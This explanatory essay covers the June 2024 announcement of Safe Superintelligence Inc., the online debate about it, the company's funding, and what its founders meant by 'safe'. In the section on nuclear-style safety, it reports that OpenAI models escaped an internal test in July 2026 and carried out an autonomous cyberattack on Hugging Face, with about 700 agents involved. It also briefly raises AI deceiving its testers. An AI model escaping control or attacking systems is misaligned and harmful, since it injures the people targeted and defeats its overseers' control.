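# The Hacker News Discussion of Safe Superintelligence Inc., June 2024

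## The announcement of 19 June 2024 and the thread about it

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is an American artificial intelligence company that Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy announced on 19 June 2024. Its founders want to build a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task, and intend to sell nothing until they do. Sutskever had left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a month earlier. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers and startup founders, users posted hundreds of comments under a link to the new company's website. The founders had not explained how a company without a product would fund itself, what they meant by "safe", or why outsiders should trust a laboratory that told them so little.

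### The founders and the break with OpenAI

Sutskever was by far the best known of the three. He made his name with research on neural networks at the University of Toronto, then joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories (Metz, 2024). At Toronto, he and two others created AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that turned much of the field towards deep learning. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and became its chief scientist.

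Gross came from the business side. According to his personal website, he co-founded Cue, a search engine that Apple bought in 2013, ran AI and search projects at Apple until 2017, and was then a partner at the startup investor Y Combinator, where he started the AI program. He also invested in startups, often with the investor Nat Friedman. Wikipedia's *Daniel Gross (entrepreneur)* lists Uber, Figma and GitHub among his investments, along with AI companies such as Character.ai and Perplexity. Gross became SSI's chief executive and held the post until 2025, when he left for Meta. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) counted his departure among the notable defections of the AI hiring wars. Levy, the least public of the founders, had headed what the Wikipedia article calls OpenAI's "Optimization Team".

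In 2024, most people outside the field who knew Sutskever's name knew it from a failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the company's board, which included Sutskever, dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. According to Futurism's *Et Tu, Ilya?*, Sutskever orchestrated the dismissal and broke the news to Altman over a video call. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave. Within three days Sutskever had said publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions and had signed the staff letter calling on the board to resign. Altman returned to his job within a week of his dismissal.

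The board said it removed Altman over a lack of candour, and Sutskever did not publicly give his own reasons at the time. A lot of the later coverage of SSI still treated the episode as a safety researcher's revolt against a salesman. The episode did show that Sutskever was willing to act against Altman and then, under pressure, to help bring him back. People who later had to decide how far to trust his new company could point to either action.

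Altman wrote to staff that he had "zero ill will" towards Sutskever, but Sutskever lost his board seat. According to Time, Altman said only that the company was discussing how Sutskever could continue his work there. Sutskever then largely dropped out of public view. After reposting an OpenAI message in December, he shared nothing on X until he announced his departure.

His last big project at OpenAI was the superalignment team, which he and Jan Leike had led since July 2023. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. The usual methods reward a model during training for answers that people judge to be good, so they weaken once the model's work is too difficult for people to check. The team was supposed to find methods that would still work for systems much smarter than their supervisors. OpenAI gave it four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power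 the company had secured by then.

On 14 May 2024 Sutskever said that he was leaving OpenAI for a project that was "very personally meaningful" to him. Leike resigned immediately afterwards. Fortune (2024) grouped their departures with those of Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking information, and asked whether OpenAI was losing its safety staff. Leike soon wrote on X that he had left because OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team less than a year after forming it.

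SSI looks much like that team rebuilt as a company, without the products. Reporters made the connection at once. Hetzner (2024), in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*, told the two stories as one, and TechRadar's *OpenAI co-founder's new company promises 'Safe Superintelligence'* called the company a direct response to what had shaken Sutskever at OpenAI. That was a reasonable inference about his motives, but the founders did not mention OpenAI in their announcement.

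### What the founders announced

Sutskever broke the news on X with the words "I am starting a new company" and a link to a nearly bare website. The text that Safe Superintelligence published there runs to little more than two hundred words. (The founders used the letters SSI in it both for the company and for the thing they wanted to build. Here they mean the company.)

The announcement began with the forecast that "Superintelligence is within reach." It gave no date or evidence, yet the rest of the plan depends on this forecast, because a company that will sell nothing until it has a superintelligence needs the wait to be short enough for somebody to finance.

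The founders then promised "one goal and one product". They called SSI the first "straight-shot" laboratory of its kind, meaning that it would go directly to superintelligence without releasing anything on the way. AI News, a digest of AI posts, quoted Sutskever using the same phrase on X, where he added that a small team would do the work and that it would depend on "revolutionary breakthroughs". This was a clear break with the practice of OpenAI, which had long argued for releasing a series of steadily stronger models so that it could learn from real use how its systems fail and society would have time to adjust. Releases also bring in revenue, but a company with customers has to serve them, and researchers who might be working on a distant problem end up working on the next launch. By taking a straight shot, SSI would avoid that distraction but give up the income and practical experience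 that releases provide.

Sutskever was blunter in an interview with Ashlee Vance of Bloomberg, published the same day. He said the first product would be the safe superintelligence, and the company "will not do anything else up until then". Transformer's *Ilya Sutskever is betting on very cheap superintelligence* picked out this passage as the most intriguing part of the news, ahead of the goal itself. Sutskever's wording leaves the company much less room to sell a trial version or license some of its research than a stated focus on one product would. It also gave readers a commitment they could later check.

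The founders said they would approach safety and capabilities (what a system can do) "in tandem", as technical problems that call for breakthroughs in engineering and science. By contrast, in many AI companies one group builds a model and another examines it for dangers afterwards. The founders also treated safety as something engineers can solve, and their text does not mention laws, outside inspectors or public consent. Sutskever explained the word "safe" that day by comparing it with nuclear safety, in a remark quoted in GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*

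The next sentence is the most ambitious in the announcement and the hardest to interpret. The founders wrote that SSI would advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". Doing both is possible only if capability work waits whenever safety work falls behind. The founders did not say they would wait, and they offered no measure by which anyone could tell which was ahead. The sentence describes an intention, and readers' opinions of it will depend mostly on their opinions of the founders.

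"This way, we can scale in peace," the founders wrote. In AI research, scaling means training larger models with more data and more computing power, which is expensive. The founders said that with a single focus, the staff would have no product cycles and little management overhead to distract them, and that the business model would insulate "safety, security, and progress" from "short-term commercial pressures". They objected to short-term pressures but did not renounce profit, and nothing in their text prevents SSI from eventually earning a great deal by selling a superintelligence. They also did not describe the business model. The Information likened the proposal to an advertisement for investors who could live without any business plan. The founders wrote that their investors were "aligned" with the goal but did not name any.

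The offices would be in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, where the founders said they had "deep roots" and could recruit well. Sutskever and Gross both spent part of their childhood in Israel, and Palo Alto is in Silicon Valley. Most coverage did not discuss the choice of cities, but it bothered at least one reader of *Safe Superintelligence Inc* (2024), a post on a software blog, who commented that Israel was not peaceful and that a company there might be pressured to set aside its principles.

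Nearly a quarter of the announcement is a recruiting pitch, which partly explains its confident tone and lack of detail. The founders wanted a "lean, cracked team" ("cracked" is slang for extremely skilled) of engineers and researchers who would work on superintelligence "and nothing else". They offered these recruits the chance to do their life's work.

### Hacker News and the June thread

Many of the people the founders hoped to hire read Hacker News. The site is owned by Y Combinator, a firm that invests small sums in large numbers of very young companies and coaches their founders, and that also employs the site's moderators. The site's first readers came from that circle, and it later drew a much wider technical audience. Many readers are programmers, many have founded or worked at startups, and some invest in them. Those with startup experience know what investors ask of a company and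 what happens to its plans when money runs short, so they were well placed to judge the commercial half of SSI's announcement, though most had no special knowledge of alignment research.

Gross, who co-founded Safe Superintelligence, had been a partner at Y Combinator, which owns Hacker News. Altman, who was involved in the quarrel that preceded the company's founding, had been Y Combinator's president from 2014 to 2019. There is no sign that these personal connections affected how the moderators handled the discussion.

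Any registered user of Hacker News can submit a link, and other users vote it up. The software divides a story's points by a power of its age, so a new story that gains votes quickly can overtake an older one with more points, and most stories leave the front page within about a day. Comments within a thread are ranked in much the same way, with replies nested under the comment they answer. Users with enough points can also vote comments down. User flags, moderator decisions and an automatic penalty for heated discussions also affect the order. Readers can see the order of the comments but not their scores. A comment at the top of a thread is one that voters liked, often early on, which is weaker evidence of what the whole readership thought than newcomers to the site tend to assume.

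The June thread is Hacker News item 40730156. *Safe Superintelligence Inc*, the blog post with the comment about Tel Aviv, links to it as where the blogger found the announcement. Two automated feeds that repost popular Hacker News stories recorded a submission under the company's name while it was still gathering votes, one at 579 points and 375 comments, the other at 583 points and 383 comments. The final comment count must have been higher, and the final points total probably was too.

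Those figures put SSI among the site's more popular stories of the month, though far from the most discussed. The story about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released a day later, had 639 points and 271 comments in both feeds. SSI had no product to try, but its story drew more comments with fewer points. A high ratio of comments to points often accompanies disagreement, but this comparison is rough because the feeds recorded stories at different moments. A US Supreme Court ruling later in June had about twice as many comments as points. The closest match to SSI was an essay against AI hype, submitted as "Please don't mention AI again", which had 587 points and 378 comments in one feed.

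A search of sites that mirror Hacker News found no readable copy of the June thread's comments, so it remains unknown which comments ranked highest, what their tone was and how much of the discussion was about side issues. One mirror does have a September 2024 thread on SSI's first funding round, but its commenters already knew that the company had raised $1 billion, so their remarks don't show what readers thought in June.

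The announcement also reached two forums whose members had been discussing the dangers of advanced AI for years. On LessWrong, a site for long essays on reasoning and AI risk, one commenter wished that every leading laboratory would forgo products as SSI had, so that researchers could work on safety problems that matter for superintelligence instead of on superficial control of what chatbots write. A counterpoint was that rival laboratories might become more afraid that SSI was ahead of them. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with money and careers, a short post linking to the announcement drew only six comments. One reader saw a disturbing pattern in which an unhappy engineer leaves an AI company to found a safer one, and the market then turns it into another competitor.

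Most commenters on both forums assumed that someone might build a superintelligence, and they asked whether one more laboratory would make the outcome better or worse. The few readers who replied to the software blog post were less willing to accept that premise. One thought that most of the work on language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, was a parlor trick. Another said the most important technical problem of the age was the climate crisis, not safe superintelligence, as the founders had claimed.

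## Whether a company with nothing to sell could pay its way

Training a leading AI model takes an enormous amount of computing power, and in June 2024 the cost was rising fast. Transformer collected current figures on the day of SSI's announcement. Altman had said that GPT-4, OpenAI's big 2023 model, cost about $100 million to train. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected models costing $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025. Many experts thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a human at most tasks, would need a computing cluster costing $100 billion or more. A company would also have to pay salaries.

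Most AI companies can meet part of such a bill from sales. SSI had ruled that out, and Transformer argued that nobody could raise $100 billion from investors without a product roadmap. It inferred that Sutskever must expect to need far less, perhaps $10 billion for AGI, with superintelligence soon after because the AGI systems could do much of the remaining research. Larger versions of existing language models were unlikely to reach AGI on that budget, so he would need much more efficient algorithms. Transformer also suggested that he might be hoping for government money or might have won over a large company such as Apple or Nvidia, but it considered both less likely because he would have to give up control.

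The inference assumes that Sutskever had a budget for the whole project. Founders often raise enough for the first few years and count on their results to bring in later funding.

OpenAI's history added to the doubts. It too began by promising independence from commerce, but Fortune (2024) recounted that it in effect became a commercial enterprise "to pay the bills" for its computing, as Altman put it. It set up a for-profit arm with capped returns for investors such as Microsoft, while a non-profit board kept control. Matt Levine, a Bloomberg columnist whom Willison (2024) quoted that week, joked that OpenAI now periodically produced a new company promising to build AGI safely, free of the commercial pressures at OpenAI. Newcomer, a startup newsletter, expected that Sutskever's need for vast sums would test his pledge to insulate the company from such pressures.

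Without the June thread's comments, the fullest record of the argument among Hacker News users is the September 2024 thread about SSI's first $1 billion. There, koolala asked whether the money would corrupt SSI's commitment to safety as an earlier billion had corrupted OpenAI's commitment to openness. When signatoremo pointed out that Sutskever had publicly ruled out any product before safe superintelligence, lupire answered that OpenAI had also made many public claims that were now obsolete, and that "money changes people."

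Another commenter, jchonphoenix, noted that OpenAI's first billion was a donation to a non-profit, so nobody expected a return on it. That makes OpenAI a worse precedent for SSI, which took its first billion from venture capital firms. Still, OpenAI sought customers because its costs outgrew what donors would give. SSI would need customers only if its costs outgrew what investors would give, an amount nobody knew in 2024.

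### Why investors might pay anyway

The September thread opened with gigatexal asking how investors in companies like this would ever get their money back. The most careful answer, from reissbaker, started with how venture capital works. A venture firm buys stakes in many young companies and expects most of them to fail. If a fund invests equally in 100 companies and loses everything on 99 of them, but the last stake grows 300-fold, the fund still triples its money. A partner therefore cares less about a company's most likely outcome than about how large the best one would be and whether the team has a real chance of reaching it.

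SSI's best possible outcome was very large. If the company built a system more intelligent than people, reissbaker argued, it could use that system to improve itself, faster and probably far more cheaply than any rival could, and would be well ahead by the time competitors reached its starting point. Sutskever's record also made him an easy person to bet on. Even so, reissbaker thought SSI would most likely fail. Its attention to safety might slow it down, free open-source models might leave too little funding for independent laboratories, or AGI might be out of reach in our lifetimes, in which case SSI would close without producing anything it could sell.

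This is a fair account of how venture investors think, but it doesn't show what they should have paid. Any laboratory aiming at superintelligence could make the same case, and if reissbaker was right about the runaway lead, only one of them can have that lead. Friedman later wrote in *Does Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence company make any sense?* that SSI makes almost no sense as a normal startup, and he narrowed the bet to Sutskever himself, fairly short timelines and the limits of current language models.

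The commenter jhylau gave a less flattering explanation. Most of the money in a venture fund belongs to its limited partners, such as pension funds and university endowments, and they pay the firm a yearly fee of around 2%. On a $5 billion fund that is $100 million a year, however the investments turn out. To keep such fees coming, the firm has to raise another fund every two or three years. Because it can't sell most of its stakes in the old fund until long after that, it shows its limited partners paper gains.

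If a fund buys SSI shares at a valuation of $5 billion and another investor later buys in at a much higher price, the fund can record a paper gain before it receives any cash. That gain raises the fund's internal rate of return, the annualised growth rate on which, according to jhylau, the staff of pension funds and endowments earn their bonuses. Few of them stay in their jobs long enough to see the cash come back. Since Sutskever would surely raise more money, jhylau considered SSI "almost a guaranteed markup", even if it eventually went bust.

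lazzlazzlazz replied, "This couldn't be less true," and wrote that partners at the largest funds work almost entirely for DPI, the cash a fund has paid out to its limited partners divided by the cash they have paid in. A firm keeps a share of the profits on its investments, and lazzlazzlazz said that this share brings in far more than the fees, which mostly cover running costs, and that paying out cash is the only sure way to raise the next fund. Another commenter, baxtr, agreed that a firm could raise one fund on paper gains, but not two or three. conradev thought a firm could raise that many, because it may raise and spend them all before anybody sees the returns on the first.

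Nobody in this exchange offered data, and jhylau conceded that funds do want to find real winners. A fund partner can hope for cash in fifteen years and still need a markup in two. The disagreement matters for SSI because it concerns how patient its backers would be. Investors who believe in the final payoff can wait years without news, but those who depend on markups need someone to invest at a higher valuation every couple of years.

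### Odds of 1 in 400

One commenter, throwawayk7h, used SSI's valuation to estimate how likely investors thought it was to succeed. The commenter argued that a superintelligence that cured every disease would be worth at least $2 trillion, and investors had valued SSI at $5 billion. A fair price for a gamble is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it, so dividing $5 billion by $2 trillion gives a chance of 1 in 400, which throwawayk7h took as the highest that investors could believe. At the $32 billion valuation SSI reached in 2025, the same division gives about 1 in 62.

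The $2 trillion prize is a guess, and slashdave objected that no amount of intelligence could cure every disease without experimental data. Even if the figure is right, the calculation leaves out dilution. When a company raises money by selling new shares, its existing investors own a smaller fraction of it. If SSI sells enough shares to halve an early investor's stake, the chance of winning has to be twice as high to justify the price that investor paid.

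Delay makes a bigger difference. throwawayk7h assumed that Sutskever expected superintelligence within a decade or so. An investor who wants a return of 20% a year, which is reasonable for something this risky, needs the money to grow about 6.2-fold in ten years. To that investor, a payoff of $2 trillion in ten years is worth about $323 billion today.

| Assumption | Chance needed at $5 billion | Chance needed at $32 billion |
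|---|---|---|
| Price divided by prize | 1 in 400 | 1 in 62 |
| Later share sales halve the stake | 1 in 200 | 1 in 31 |
| Ten-year wait at 20% a year | 1 in 65 | 1 in 10 |
| Dilution and delay together | 1 in 32 | 1 in 5 |

throwawayk7h was wrong to treat 1 in 400 as the upper limit. On these assumptions, somebody who bought at $32 billion needed to believe there was about a 1 in 5 chance of a $2 trillion success, far more confidence than people usually have in a lottery ticket.

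But investors could also profit if SSI never built a superintelligence, because a larger company might buy it at a good price for its researchers or one useful invention. Suppose the investors of 2024 saw a one in four chance of a sale at $10 billion. That chance alone would be worth $2.5 billion, half the valuation at which they invested, and would halve the odds they needed on superintelligence.

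A headline valuation can also mislead. 虎嗅's *没有产品、没有营收，这家AI公司如何做到51亿美元估值？* (2026), a Chinese translation of a Forbes article, describes the financing of Ineffable Intelligence, another AI lab without a product. Investors first put in $11 million at a valuation of about $55 million, not counting the new money. Roughly a month later the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $4 billion, again not counting the new money, and the press reported that it was worth $5.1 billion. Averaged over both sales, the price investors paid valued the company at about $3.2 billion. There is no sign that SSI raised money this way. Several commenters in the September thread suspected that its first billion would arrive in instalments as the company hit milestones, although Reuters had reported that SSI raised it in cash.

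### Raising money and having a business

SSI was very good at raising money. It had ten employees when it raised its first billion dollars, according to the Reuters report quoted in *Safe Superintelligence Inc*, and its backers included the well-known venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that SSI was in talks to raise money at a valuation of more than $30 billion and had no product ready for market. That spring, SSI raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. The Decoder reported that the investment firm Greenoaks led the round with $500 million and that Google and Nvidia also invested.

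jhylau had predicted this markup. A fund that bought in September 2024 could now record its shares at roughly six times what it had paid, and there was still no report that any investor had received cash. Another prediction in the thread did less well. huevosabio had guessed that 80% of the first billion would go to Nvidia and a data-centre company within six months, but SSI reportedly did most of its research on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs.

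Around the time of the 2025 round, Meta tried to buy SSI. Sutskever refused, though Gross later left for Meta. A sale near the $32 billion valuation would have turned the early investors' paper gain of about six times into a real one. Meta's attempt showed that the lesser outcomes in the calculation above were worth something, but also that investors could not count on a sale while Sutskever was unwilling.

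The largest deal came on 27 July 2026, when SSI and Nvidia announced a long-term partnership. Hardware was a large part of it. SSI gained access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), and expected its computing power to grow tenfold within twelve months. The companies did not publish the size of Nvidia's investment, but Bloomberg and the Financial Times put it at $5 billion, according to the Chinese report *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (智东西, 2026). Nvidia had looked privately at SSI's research before the deal.

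SSI's total funding is unclear. 智东西 cites PitchBook, a database of private companies, for a figure of $7 billion before Nvidia's investment, but the two known rounds add up to $3 billion. Either SSI raised another $4 billion without announcing it, or PitchBook had already counted some of Nvidia's money. If the reports about Nvidia are right, the total is between $8 billion and $12 billion, close to the $10 billion that Transformer thought Sutskever had in mind. The match proves little, since SSI may well need more. Transformer was also wrong about Nvidia, which it mentioned in 2024 as a possible backer but thought unlikely to invest.

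Nvidia had its own reasons to invest. 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, pointed out that the deal moved a prominent laboratory from Google's chips to Nvidia's. According to the Forbes article translated by 虎嗅, large technology companies are less sensitive to price than other investors because their investments often come with arrangements for chips or cloud services. Nvidia may recover part of its money through hardware sales even if SSI never earns anything, so its $5 billion is weaker evidence of SSI's commercial prospects than the same sum from a pension fund would be.

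At the time of the Nvidia deal, SSI had no customers or revenue and did not intend to sell AI products in the near future. According to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), which carries a Chinese version of a report by the venture firm Leonis Capital, investors have put $94.3 billion into 119 new AI laboratories since 2024, and most of these laboratories still have no revenue.

Leonis compares these laboratories with biotechnology companies, which also spend investors' money for years before selling anything. A new drug has to pass a series of clinical trials, however, and investors can revise their price after each one. The AI laboratories have no equivalent tests, and strong demand for shares in one round can become a reason for a higher price in the next, much as jhylau described. But Leonis also argues that a laboratory with a real breakthrough can reach paying customers within months. If so,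 SSI could become a business quickly, provided it has a breakthrough and is willing to sell it.

### What became of the straight shot

By November 2025 Sutskever was less firm about that second condition. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw merit in going straight to superintelligence, because it kept SSI out of day-to-day market competition. But he said the plan might change, both because superintelligence might take a long time and because there was value in having the best AI out in the world where people could see what it could do. Even if SSI did go straight to superintelligence, he said, it would release the system gradually. When Patel asked how the company would make money, he replied that it was concentrating on research for now and that the answer would reveal itself.

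The promise of June 2024 was now a default that he might drop. His first reason for dropping it was a possible longer wait, which the sceptics would also have given as a reason because it means more years of bills without revenue. But he did not accept that SSI was short of computing power. He argued that larger companies use much of theirs to serve customers, so the gap in computing power left for research is smaller than the gap in total computing power.

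In August 2026 word spread that SSI was about to release its first model. Gavin Baker, founder of the investment firm Atreides Management, said on a podcast early that month that the company planned to release it in August. Later that month Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just been given access to a new model, which he did not name, and that its release would be the most important of the year. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese article that collected the hints, took him to mean SSI's model, partly because his firm is an investor in SSI.

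Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported similar news in Israel. In the newspaper's Hebrew edition, *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* (גלעד, 2026) described a product meant to overcome the limited memory of existing models and adapt to each user in real time. That sounds like an ordinary, if impressive, AI product that people would pay for. Releasing it would mean giving up the straight shot, unless SSI called it a superintelligence. In the September thread, crappybird had predicted that SSI would do that once the pressure to release something became too great.

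News searches for the months up to December 2026 found no report of a launch. The latest article they found on Sutskever, *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist and SSI co-founder* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), dates from 18 September and is about his prediction that AI will one day do everything people can. SSI may have shown a model privately, and if Casado was writing about SSI, at least one of its investors had access to it by late August. But a public release by such a closely watched company would have been hard to miss, so SSI very probably still had nothing on sale two and a half years after its founders announced it.

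## What "safe" was supposed to mean

On the day of the announcement, Sutskever said that by "safe" he meant "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'", in a remark quoted by GZERO Media. Trust and safety is the internet industry's name for moderating content and preventing abuse by users. Sutskever had also used the nuclear comparison in earlier remarks, transcribed in *Ilya Sutskever’s thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*. There he named alignment as his first concern about superintelligence and likened it to the problem facing people who build a nuclear reactor for energy and have to make sure it behaves.

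Typical trust and safety work involves teaching a chatbot to refuse to help users break into someone's computer. OpenAI trained its GPT-5.6 model to refuse such requests even when users disguise them. Because no single safeguard stops a determined user, the company also added checks that run while the model answers, signals from the user's account, and monitoring.

A failure of the nuclear kind can happen without anyone misusing the system. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping an internal test. No customer had asked for it. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the episode along with escapes at Anthropic. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its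 *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack.

Sutskever's contrast mixes up two things, who causes a harm and how big it is. Separating them gives four cases.

| | Limited harm | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| A user causes it | Someone gets a chatbot to write abuse | Someone gets instructions for making a deadly virus |
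| The system causes it | It invents facts or gives racially biased answers | It escapes its makers' control and they cannot stop it |

He clearly wanted SSI to prevent the escape and leave the written abuse to other companies. The other two cases are harder to classify. Old Unix Geek, a reader who commented on the blog post *Safe Superintelligence Inc*, took Sutskever's side and wrote that a safe superintelligence might well tell you that you are obese. But the same reader's first example of safety was a system that won't tell users how to engineer viruses to kill people they hate. That example combines harm on a nuclear scale with an ordinary trust and safety remedy, refusing a user.

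GZERO Media asked whether a system would still be safe if it perpetuated racial bias, hallucinated answers or deceived its users. SSI could reasonably leave bias and invented facts to others if it had to choose. Deception is harder to leave out, because a system that deceives its users may also deceive the engineers who test it, and then they can't tell whether it is safe in the nuclear sense.

### What makes a reactor safe

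Nuclear engineers start with physics they understand. In a reactor, each uranium nucleus that splits releases neutrons that can split others. Nearly all appear at once, but well under 1% arrive seconds later. A reactor that needs the late ones to keep the reaction going changes power slowly enough for people and machines to control it. Enrico Fermi's team knew this before it started the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942. The team had built and measured smaller piles of uranium and graphite that could not sustain a reaction, and used the results to calculate how large the reactor had to be.

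Engineers assume that something will go wrong anyway. In a typical power reactor, the fuel pellets hold most of the radioactive material. The pellets sit inside metal tubes, the tubes inside a steel vessel, and the vessel inside a containment building. A serious release requires several of these barriers to fail.

Nuclear engineers also combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators to estimate how often a reactor core will suffer serious damage. American regulators use a benchmark of about once in 10,000 years of operation per reactor. The actual rate has been higher, since the world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in all, and the five meltdowns at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima alone imply a rate of about one in 4,000. Outsiders could make this comparison because the industry had published estimates. A plant's operator also doesn't decide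 alone whether it is safe enough to run, since a government regulator has to license it and can shut it down.

Safe Superintelligence's announcement contained little like this. The founders called safety a technical problem that they would solve through breakthroughs they had not yet made. They described no barriers, gave no acceptable rate of failure and mentioned no outside body with the power to refuse permission. The closest they came was a promise to insulate safety from commercial pressure. A nuclear inspector would see the value of that, since operators who need to keep a plant earning may put off repairs, but the promise concerns the operator's motives rather than the machine itself.

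The announcement was too short to be expected to contain a full safety case, but SSI did not supply one later either. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) found no published paper from the company in more than two years. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that these were systems "that we don't know how to build". So the comparison conveyed how serious a failure would be, but SSI had not publicly shown that it had anything like a reactor engineer's means of preventing one.

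### Arguments over the word

The following arguments may or may not have come up in the June thread, but people made all of them elsewhere, some that week and others earlier or later.

In *Safe Superintelligence Inc*, Michael Tsai said he did not understand how the founders could know whether their work was safe. Lance Ulanoff went further in TechRadar and called the company's name an oxymoron. He compared developing AI to racing a soapbox car downhill with no brakes and a driver who understands 80% of the controls. He thought the most any company could promise was "responsible" superintelligence, and that full safety was an illusion.

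Engineers don't use "safe" to mean free of all risk, the sense in which Ulanoff is right. The regulators' benchmark for reactors openly accepts some accidents. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the aim should be to get extremely good results from AI without killing everyone, rather than to prevent every harm. It also points out that people can already build AI systems that won't destroy the world. The difficulty is building a safe one that is powerful enough to matter.

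Patel made a better case against designing safety in advance than anyone did in 2024. He told Sutskever he could not think of another engineering discipline in which people had made the finished product safer mostly by thinking about it. Aeroplanes crash less often than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux are harder to find, because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. Sutskever replied that SSI would release even a superintelligence gradually.

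Learning from failures works only if people survive them and stay in charge. A crashed plane can't resist its investigators, but a superintelligence may. Windows On Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), which deliberately states its points without hedges, is optimistic, arguing that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence and that detecting problems matters more than preventing them. Hugging Face's detection of the July 2026 attack fits that view, but the attackers were far from superintelligent.

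In *Ilya Sutskever created a new AGI startup*, the LessWrong discussion of the announcement, one commenter refused to accept Sutskever or any other individual as the final judge of whether a superintelligence was safe, especially if that person was building it. At minimum, the commenter wanted a plan that independent technical experts had reviewed and approved, with most of it in place before anyone built the dangerous system.

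RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, has turned this demand into a research programme. Its founders argue that testing can find failures but cannot show that a whole class of them is absent. They want to copy cryptography, where researchers define what an attacker can do and what must stay secret, then build a method and analyse its guarantees before anyone relies on it. They also want to know whether such guarantees still hold when a model is part of a larger system of tools, people and institutions.

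Fermi's reactor is a good precedent for designing safety in first, since his team did much of the safety work before the reactor was built. But Fermi knew which quantity to measure, whereas there is no agreed quantity for "will not harm humanity". RESI lists precise definitions of safety as work still to be done, and predicts proofs that some goals are unachievable. The standard seems right to me, but nobody, including SSI, could have met it in 2024.

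Tsai also thought people feared what humans would do with AI, which SSI couldn't control, more than what AI would do by itself. A system that perfectly obeys its owners is safe for them, but everyone else's safety depends on what the owners want. Similarly, a nuclear reactor that never melts down can still make plutonium for a bomb, so inspectors check separately where the material goes.

People may not be safe even if their AIs do exactly as they wish. Sutskever described to Patel a future in which every person has an AI that earns money for them, argues for their interests in politics and sends back a little report. The person says "Great, keep it up" and no longer takes part in anything. Sutskever called that precarious. His proposed remedy, which he said he didn't like, was for people to become part AI through a more advanced brain implant.

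### "Safety always remains ahead"

Safe Superintelligence's most specific promise about safety was to keep it always ahead of capabilities, however quickly they grew. This means that SSI's safety methods must always be able to control a more capable system than the best one it has built. While the methods are far ahead, the promise doesn't slow SSI down. Once capabilities have almost caught up, SSI can make its systems more capable only as fast as it improves its safety methods. To keep its promise and also be the first to build a superintelligence, it must have safety methods that work on one before any rival builds one without them.

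An outsider could check the promise if SSI published a measure of C, a measure of S and a rule for what happens when the gap closes. Existing benchmarks give a rough idea of C. S is much harder to measure because it describes systems more powerful than any the company has, so the company has to extrapolate from weaker ones. Fermi could extrapolate from his small piles to the large one because he understood the physics that connected them.

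SSI published none of the three. A LessWrong commenter gave two possible meanings of "ahead", and the founders' sentence fits both. SSI might do the bare minimum that makes a product tolerable to society, or it might invest until independent experts agreed it had a 90% chance of solving the alignment of superintelligence before building anything dangerous. Even the stricter meaning accepts a 1 in 10 chance of not solving the problem in time. Another commenter asked when safety had ever been ahead, and argued that a company would first have to stop advancing capabilities to put it there.

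Sutskever made the promise harder to interpret three months later. In a Reuters interview carried in The Star's *Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup* (2024), he said that SSI had identified a mountain to climb, that everything known about AI would change at the top, and that "the most important superintelligence safety work" would take place then. This sounds like a plan to advance capability first and work on safety second. It is consistent with the promise only if the top is a new kind of AI that is still weak enough to control, and SSI stops making it more capable until the safety work is done.

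Sutskever's ideas about generalisation, the ability to apply what a system has learned to new situations, suggest another reading. He told Patel that a system's grasp of human values and its ability to pursue them are both fragile, and he wondered whether both were cases of unreliable generalisation. If so, one discovery could make AI both more capable and easier to align, which would give a concrete meaning to the founders' phrase about approaching safety and capabilities "in tandem". It would also make "ahead" nearly meaningless, since C and S would rise together. But Sutskever said it was not yet possible to answer what much better generalisation would do. The discovery might immediately improve a system's abilities but improve its values less, or not at all.

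The most charitable LessWrong commenter thought a "high-integrity version" of the plan would do more good than harm. Sutskever had been fairly high-integrity as far as the commenter knew, and they would love to see him spend a great deal of venture capital on alignment. A high-integrity version would presumably require SSI to set limits in advance and stop when it reached them, whatever its investors wanted. The commenter did not expect this to happen, and added that SSI's good conduct would not stop anyone else from releasing a catastrophically unsafe system.

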